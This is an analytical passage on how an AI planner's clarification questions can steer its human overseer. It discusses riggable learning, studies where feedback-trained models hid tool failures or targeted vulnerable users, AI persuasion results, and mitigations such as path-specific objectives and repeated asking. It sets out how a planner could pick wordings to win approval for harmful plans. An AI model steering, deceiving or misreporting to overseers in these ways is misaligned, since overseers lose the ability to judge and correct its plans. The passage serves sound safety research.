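A leading question, such as "You'd like the bean one, wouldn't you?", gets the answer "R1" 80% of the time. Everyone who wants R1 says so, and so do 60% of those who want R2. The value of this question depends on how the planner keeps score:

| Question | Scored by the answer received | Scored by what the overseer wanted |
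|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Leading | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The first score for the leading question is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4. The second score is lower because in 30% of cases the overseer wanted R2, said R1 and got the wrong burrito. A planner that scores itself by the answers it receives will ask the leading question, and the overseer will be worse off.

In each of those cases, the planner's score rises by 0.6, the difference between an easy job and a hard one, while the overseer loses 0.4. If the planner were equally good at both burritos, it would gain nothing by asking a leading question, so its incentive to ask one is strongest when people want something it does poorly. The planner's score also ignores how bad the mistake is. If the wrong burrito made the overseer ill and counted as −1, the true value of the leading question would fall to 0.28, but the planner would still score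 it at 0.88.

A planner that treated the answer as evidence, and knew how strongly its question led people, would conclude after hearing "R1" that there was only a 62.5% chance that the overseer wanted R1. It would therefore value the leading question at 0.58 and ask the neutral one instead. But this requires an accurate model of how wording affects answers. It also requires the overseer to have had a settled preference before being asked. Otherwise, there may be nothing for the planner to discover except the answer its question produces.

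Armstrong and colleagues turn this distinction into two formal conditions. They treat learning as a rule that gives each possible aim R a probability, P(R | h), based on the history h of what the agent has done and seen.

- Learning is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change, on average, the aim it will end up with. In the burrito example, a planner that believes what it hears ends up aiming for R1 half the time after the neutral question and 80% of the time after the leading one, so its learning is riggable.
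- Learning is uninfluenceable if the right aim depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions do no more than reveal those facts. Formally, P(R | h) is the sum over all possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but some unriggable learning can still be influenced. In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer it gets. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals a fact, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the learning is unriggable because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds of either career. But that choice still determines the child's career whenever the parents would have disagreed.

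If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the learning is riggable, and the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother lowered the reward by 1 whichever career was right, the child would still ask her, because it would get 9 instead of the 1 it would get from asking the father. A planner that knows how its overseers differ is in the same position when it decides whom to ask.

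Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's aim is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its aim but not the side it will play. Reversing leaves "white wins" and "black wins" equally likely to be its aim, so this counts as unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its aim and then loses on purpose.

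Armstrong and colleagues also ran small simulations of the career example. A robot on a grid of twelve squares could fetch money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and lost 0.1 for each move. Until it asked a parent, it treated the two careers as equally likely.

In one test, the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. But the robot's aim wasn't settled until it heard an answer, so it went to the mother first and earned 9.5. In another test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The robot avoided them and took the money. It valued this at 4.9 because it still gave the two careers equal weight, but for a future doctor the result was worth −0.1.

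A riggable planner may send clarification requests whose answers it already knows, which adds to the query burden, and may avoid requests whose answers would make its job harder. A good trigger rule doesn't prevent this avoidance unless it overrides the planner's incentive. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A conservative planner whose overseer keeps adding approved examples seems to fit that description.

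### Leading questions from a chatbot

The most direct experimental evidence about questions concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which were misleading. One of the five was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

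The first of these groups filled in an online form. The second answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The third talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which also commented on each answer. The researchers had told it to agree with people and reinforce what they said, so it might praise someone for remembering the car. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five misleading details that people remembered falsely:

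| Group | Straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The questions alone roughly doubled the rate of false memories. It made no clear difference whether a form or a scripted chatbot asked them, so the wording seems to have mattered more than whether a machine was asking. When a chatbot also gave confirming replies, the rate was about ten percentage points higher than with the scripted chatbot. After a week, the gap between the confirming chatbot group and the control group had narrowed from about 26 points to 16, mainly because the control group's memories became less accurate. People in the confirming group were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own.

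Chan and colleagues wrote the misleading questions, so the experiment shows how leading questions affect people but doesn't measure how often an AI would choose to ask them. Remembering a robbery is also different from judging a plan. But a planner's questions can imply facts in the same way. If the planner asks whether to file the results of the safety test with the recipe, the overseer may later remember that someone tested the burrito.

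### Models trained to win approval

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether AI systems learn to influence people when training rewards them for approval. Both mainly examined the systems' statements and advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

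In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned an error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened and ask for more information. The last two could pass for ordinary clarification requests, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" That question doesn't contain a lie, and a user who gives up the trip never finds out that the tool failed.

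Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying but led the model to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

The model also learned to treat users differently. In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of users open to manipulation and gave the model descriptions of each user's character. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. If a planner learned which of its overseers was easiest to lead, tests of its average behaviour might miss this too.

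These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed their feedback to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which users enjoy the harmful thing the model talks them into, is unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small and old by 2026 standards.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work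 more often:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence and making more consistent arguments. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run.

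Later work casts doubt on how far this finding applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original study's code. (Carroll was also one of the lead researchers on the study with simulated users.) The system that rewarded answers about the passages was not given the passages. The model being trained received only their openings, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

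Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using complete passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. That pattern didn't return when they put the faults back but kept the newer model, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result was therefore fragile, and the faults alone may not explain it. The researchers re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

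The faulty version may be a better model of a novel plan than the corrected one. In the corrected version the passage is complete, so a model can earn approval by being right. But if a planner can't work out what its nanomachine will do to the liver and its overseer can't check, approval depends mostly on how the plan sounds.

### Persuasion by current systems

More recent experiments show how well AI systems can change people's minds when researchers tell them to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus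 4.6, to persuade by providing information.

The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further still. Coaching the debaters on how the AI argued reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

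The AI's lead over the debaters came from the speed and length of its replies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A planner that explains its requests would normally not be limited in this way. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the topic (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), and an overseer usually knows little about a novel plan.

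The systems that made these statements were told to persuade, so the results show what current models can do, not what a planner would do when its job is to ask questions. People who changed their minds weren't necessarily wrong to do so, since some of the information may have been true and useful.

None of these experiments let a model choose its own clarification requests, rewarded it for the answers and also measured what real overseers decided. Chan and colleagues tested questions that people had written. Williams and colleagues let a model discover its own ways of influencing users, but the users were simulated.

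### The case that framing is unavoidable and often harmless

Every question has to be worded somehow and leaves something out, so a planner can't ask one without influencing the overseer. It is also hard to say which influences are objectionable. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that nobody has found a principled line between advising people and manipulating them. People tend to call an influence "advice" if they are happy with the result and "manipulation" if they aren't.

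The essay discusses a stopgap by the alignment researcher Max Harms, which would penalise an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage useful conversations as well as harmful ones. The essay objects that even plain facts can change what people want. For example, the planner should tell the overseer about the residue in the burrito because the overseer may then stop wanting the burrito.

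A more promising distinction is whether the AI is aiming at a particular answer. If the planner's score doesn't depend on whether the overseer says yes, the planner has no incentive to search for wording that gets a yes. Its questions will still influence people, but not consistently towards approval.

A planner that words its queries to get approval could get many more harmful plans past the overseer than one that doesn't. Suppose the overseer would normally refuse every harmful plan, but each possible wording of a query has a 10% chance of turning a refusal into an approval. A planner that picks its wording without regard to the answer will get about one in ten harmful plans approved. If a planner has 20 wordings, can predict which will work and chooses one to get approval, it succeeds whenever at least one of them would work. If the wordings work independently of each other, the chance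 of that is 88%, so about nine in ten plans get through. Real wordings would overlap in their effects, which would lower the figure. The overseer is equally susceptible in both cases, so the increase comes from the planner's search for a wording that works.

However, a useful planner can't be indifferent to everything in the overseer's mind. As the essay points out, an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive well unless it cares whether the person understands it. A planner that didn't care could hand over 10,000 pages of chemistry and stop there. To explain well, the AI has to notice where the person is confused and look for a better explanation. This is already an attempt to change their beliefs, which affect what they want. In principle, the AI could aim for the overseer to understand the residue without aiming for a yes or a no, but the essay doubts that these aims can be cleanly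 separated.

A planner may also gain from approval even if no one has rewarded it for the answers it gets. People will judge it by whether it gets jobs done, and approved plans get done. If developers tested the two descriptions of the nanomachine from the earlier example, they would find that dinner was on time 93.5% of the time with one and 86% with the other. They could then keep the planner that uses the flattering description without ever having looked at how it asks questions.

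## Designs that limit steering through questions

Designers can try to remove the planner's gain from a particular answer, or make that answer harder to get. The first approach changes how the planner learns and how it scores its options. The second restricts how the planner words its questions, or checks the overseer's answers by asking again. Most of these designs come from work on other problems, so applying them to clarification requests takes some guesswork.

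### Learning that the planner cannot influence

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h). The agent's history h then affects only its estimate of which world μ it is in, not which aim R is right in that world. Before the agent acts, someone therefore has to supply a prior, which gives each possible world a probability, and a rule that links each world to an aim.

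The example of the child choosing a career shows why the rule must be fixed before the child asks anyone. When the parents disagree and the child accepts the first answer it gets, the right career depends on which parent it asks. No rule that assigns a single aim to this world can match both results. A rule fixed beforehand could make the mother's answer the right one whichever parent the child asks. The father's answer would then matter only as evidence of what the mother would say.

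Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent that takes its aim from a message in an envelope. If someone wrote the message an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself and so choose its own aim. If the aim is whatever people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about what they would have written by doing so.

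More generally, designers can choose a default policy and define the right aim as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. For the burrito planner, the default could be to ask the neutral question. The planner would then try to make whichever burrito the overseer would have named in reply, so it would gain nothing by asking a leading question.

In the grid simulations, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. When the robot knew she would say "banker", it went straight to the money without asking her and earned 9.9, compared with the riggable robot's 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the robot fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9, compared with the riggable robot's −0.1. When it didn't know either parent's answer, it didn't ask the father, who was nearer, and averaged 5.0. A robot that asked him averaged 2.45 when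 scored by the mother's answer.

In these tests, the method added no questions and removed an unnecessary one. But the test environment had only twelve squares and two possible careers, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tried the method on a system that asks people questions.

The designers have to choose the default question carefully, because if it is leading, the planner will pursue whatever answer it would have produced. They also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely. A conservative planner would need a rule for interpreting every approved example that people might add later, because people can't revise the rule during the job without making the learning riggable again.

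Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the AI one reason to steer its overseer. A planner with the fixed aim of serving dinner on time still gains from describing its nanomachine favorably, because it cannot use the machine if the overseer refuses.

### No credit for changing the overseer's mind

Arbital describes a similar problem in which a user presses a button whenever an AI finds a strawberry. The AI might learn to pursue button presses instead of strawberries, and study the user to find other ways to get the button pressed. Arbital suggests tying the goal to the link between the strawberry and the button, without letting that link run through the user.

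Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a general method along these lines. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's preferences are an example. An ordinary objective gives an action credit for all its effects, including those that come about by changing the delicate part. A path-specific objective leaves those out:

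1. The designers choose a default action.
2. The system estimates what the delicate part would be like after that action.
3. It scores every possible action as if the delicate part were in that state, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test planners that ask questions, but the calculation also applies to the nanomachine from the last section. The overseer approved it 40% of the time after a plain description and 90% of the time after a flattering one, so the chance of dinner on time was 86% with the plain description and 93.5% with the flattering one. If the plain description is the default, a path-specific objective uses the 40% approval rate for both descriptions and scores both at 86%, so the planner gains nothing by choosing the flattering one.

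The planner also gains nothing by explaining clearly, so if the plain description takes slightly more work to write, it has a reason to use the flattering one. If the default is to ask nothing, asking may have no value, because the planner can learn from the overseer only through the overseer's mind. The planner would then need a separate rule to trigger questions, since the objective itself adds none.

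Arbital's *Programmer deception* argues against subtracting points when the overseer believes something false, and against adding points when they believe something true. With a penalty, the AI would look for the nearest strategy that has the same effect and escapes the penalty. The burrito planner, for example, might leave the overseer with no belief about the liver at all. With a reward, a powerful AI might fill the universe with tiny "programmers" who believe that lots of even numbers are even, and still deceive a few real programmers.

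Farquhar and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, an agent received a reward of 10 for reaching an ice cream before it melted and 1 for arriving late. A person blocked the short route, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in, while an agent with a path-specific objective took the long route. But when the researchers made the second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. A planner with a path-specific objective might likewise mislead its overseer by accident and then act on the mistaken approval.

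The second simulation modelled a system that recommended articles to users, whose tastes shifted towards whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't stop the drift, because even random recommendations changed users' tastes a little.

The design therefore protects the overseer only if accidental influence on them does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it is hard to prove. Stability is doubtful when the overseer has no settled preference, because their answer may depend on whether the planner has just asked about a dishwasher or about bleach. The system also has to estimate how the overseer would have reacted to a question it didn't ask. Experiments can't reveal this beyond a single step without further assumptions.

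There appear to be no tests of path-specific objectives from 2025 or 2026. A related method, *MONA* (2025), rewards an agent for the immediate result of each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, but not for what happens later. A planner trained this way would gain nothing by asking about a dishwasher now to get a better answer about the nanomachine later, unless the overseer saw the dishwasher question as useful. It could still gain from a single question that looks better than it is. *MONA* doesn't aim to prevent this kind of problem, which it treats as easier to fix.

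### A separate question-writer

Another option is to let the planner choose what to ask about and have a second system write the question. The second system's score must not depend on whether the overseer says yes, so that it isn't rewarded for flattering wording.

Deciding what the score should depend on is much harder, because the writer still has to make the plan understandable. Asking overseers whether they understood would reward explanations that only seem clear, so it would be better to test them. For instance, they could predict what will happen to someone who eats the burrito every day for five years. But the writer could then focus on what the test covers and neglect the rest.

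A test does not solve the open problem, described on Arbital, of explaining things to programmers without optimising the programmers. If a writer searches a million explanations for the one with the best measured effect on the overseer, the one it finds may score well because of some weakness in the overseer. Separating the writer from the planner changes the goal of the search, but the writer still selects explanations by their effect on the overseer.

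One way to avoid the search is to train the writer to imitate careful human assistants and never measure its effect on overseers. The writer would then be about as clear as those assistants, which may not be clear enough when a plan is one that none of them could have explained.

Two other ideas on Arbital would help separate the jobs. One is a "behaviorist genie", an AI that knows a great deal about the material world but is not allowed to model human minds in detail. A planner like this couldn't predict which wording would win approval. The other is an AI that can say how it might do something in principle without starting to plan how to persuade its programmers to allow it. The writer would need this kind of answer from the planner, but Arbital lists this as an open problem too.

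This design is still vulnerable to what the planner leaves out. If the planner tells the writer about the taste and the price but not the residue, an honest writer will leave out the residue too. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) found that a model's advice to users still favoured, on average, a hidden aim the model had never been shown, because other parts of the system had passed on which option to favour. That experiment used a single model, invented choices and no human users, and the adviser was not built to be neutral. There seems to be no direct test from 2025 or 2026 of a question-writer that gains nothing from the answer.

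Using a separate writer does not by itself increase the number of queries. Tests of understanding add work, since asking two test questions with each of 1,000 queries would require another 2,000 answers.

### Fixed forms and required disclosures

A fixed form gives the planner fewer ways to word a question. Some programming agents already use one. Spring (2026), which develops a framework for building software, describes a tool modelled on one in Claude Code. Each question has a text, a heading, two to four options and a setting that lets the user pick more than one. The AI still writes the text and the options, so it could steer the user through the options it includes, for example by offering only a choice between three nanomachines.

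A stricter form would also specify the content. It might require the planner to state the plan, the most familiar alternative, every harm it predicts, what it doesn't know, what it will do if the overseer refuses, and how many other plans it considered. The planner would then have to fill in the form falsely to hide a residue it knew about. It also couldn't skip the main decision by asking about a minor one, such as whether the machine should stay on after dinner.

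In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with chatbot assistants on a travel site that had sponsorship deals with some airlines. Each chatbot helped a user choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 and a comparable one for $500–700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user asked first for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0%.

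The table may have contributed little to the drop. When the user told the models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and didn't ask for a table, the rate was already down to 2.4%. Price gives a simple rule for choosing between flights, but no single number can determine whether a nanomachine should stay in the kitchen. The experiment also measured what the models recommended, not what people decided.

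The same work gives some reason to require disclosure. When users asked to book the cheaper airline, the ten models brought up the sponsored one in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. These figures depend on which AI judge is used. Over the same 1,000 replies, one judge found hidden sponsorship in 33% and another in 5%.

A form can't reveal a harm that the planner hasn't predicted, and it doesn't control which plans reach the overseer or when. It could counter some attempts to steer the overseer through the order of questions. If a group is choosing between three plans, a rule that it must compare every pair adds a third question and exposes any cycle in its preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group still has to decide what to do about the cycle. With forty dinners, comparing every pair takes 780 questions, instead of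 39 if each question eliminates one dinner.

Longer forms also take longer to read. If each of the six items above takes the overseer 30 seconds, 1,000 queries take 50 hours. Leaving out the planner's recommendation would save a little time and may also improve the answers, since in the earlier experiments the AI's verdict sometimes misled people checking facts, but its quotations did not measurably harm them.

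### Asking more than once

Suppose one wording misleads an overseer into approving a harmful plan 20% of the time. The planner asks about the same plan in three different wordings, which triples the number of questions. If the errors are independent, all three wordings mislead the overseer in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If the errors are fully correlated, whenever one wording misleads the overseer, the other two do as well, so the figure stays at 20%.

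The benefit also depends on how the planner treats mixed answers. The table shows the share of harmful plans that go ahead:

| The planner goes ahead if | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers are yes | 0.8% | 20% |
| At least two are yes | 10.4% | 20% |
| At least one is yes | 48.8% | 20% |

A planner that rewords its question until it gets a yes is more dangerous than one that asks once. The safest rule is to stop if any of the answers disagree. The answers disagree on about 48% of harmful plans if their errors are independent, but never if the errors are fully correlated, in which case the extra questions add no information.

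If the errors are shared in just one case out of ten and independent in the rest, 2.7% of harmful plans get three approvals, more than three times the figure for fully independent errors. Some overlap is likely, because three wordings that all leave out the residue will mislead in the same way, and an overseer who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Asking three people who can't confer prevents this repetition, but the same omission can still mislead all three. How much real overseers' errors would overlap on questions about plans is unclear, though people who searched the same display twice missed the same targets more often than expected by chance.

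If the planner writes all three wordings, it can create the overlap itself. In the last section's example, the planner could choose from 20 wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of turning a refusal into an approval, and could predict which would work. With one question, it got 88% of harmful plans approved. If it needs three approvals, it succeeds whenever at least three of the 20 wordings would work, which happens 32% of the time. Three wordings picked at random would all work only 0.1% of the time. Asking again therefore helps much more when something other than the planner writes or picks the wordings.

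Disagreement can also mean that the overseer has no settled preference, which is worth knowing even if no wording was misleading. But some disagreements are false alarms. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of making the overseer refuse a harmless plan, the answers will differ for about 14% of harmless plans, or 140 out of 990. Someone then has to review those plans again, on top of the 3,000 answers already given for 1,000 plans.

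Repeating only the questions about plans that could do irreversible harm would reduce the burden. If the planner picks 100 such plans from 1,000, the total is 1,200 questions. But the extra check would then cover only the plans that the planner judges dangerous.

### Conservative questions

Arbital applies conservatism to goals and to the steps of a plan. The same idea could extend to the questions the planner asks, though Arbital does not propose this. The planner would keep to questions that resemble ones people have already approved, and flag any others.

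A rule that compares each new question with approved ones would catch some steering. If all the approved questions ask whether the planner may use a method and list its effects, a question about whether the machine should stay on after dinner would stand out. The rule would also have to consider the order and timing of questions, because an ordinary question about a dishwasher can still prepare the way for the next one. Like any test of similarity, it would depend on which features it compares, since a misleading question can differ from an approved one by a single word.

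The larger difficulty is that unfamiliar plans may need unfamiliar questions. For example, nobody has approved a question about whether a household wants to live with a machine that can build anything. If the rule blocks that question, the planner has to drop the plan or describe it in familiar but more misleading terms, such as "May I use a new kitchen appliance?"

The alternative is for someone to do a further check of whether the new question is fair before it goes to the overseer. The request for this check is also a question, so it could need its own check. People can stop the regress by writing one fixed form for all such requests in advance. The form would show the new question next to the full plan, and the checker would say whether anything important is missing. The checker should be someone other than the overseer, because an overseer who has read a loaded question can't easily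 put it out of mind.

The person doing the check has to understand the plan about as well as the overseer does, so checking a question takes nearly as much work as answering it. In the earlier example, 100 plans contained 500 new types of step, and the planner asked 500 questions if one answer settled each type. If every type needs its own kind of question, people have to do 500 checks as well as give 500 answers, for a total of 1,000 tasks.
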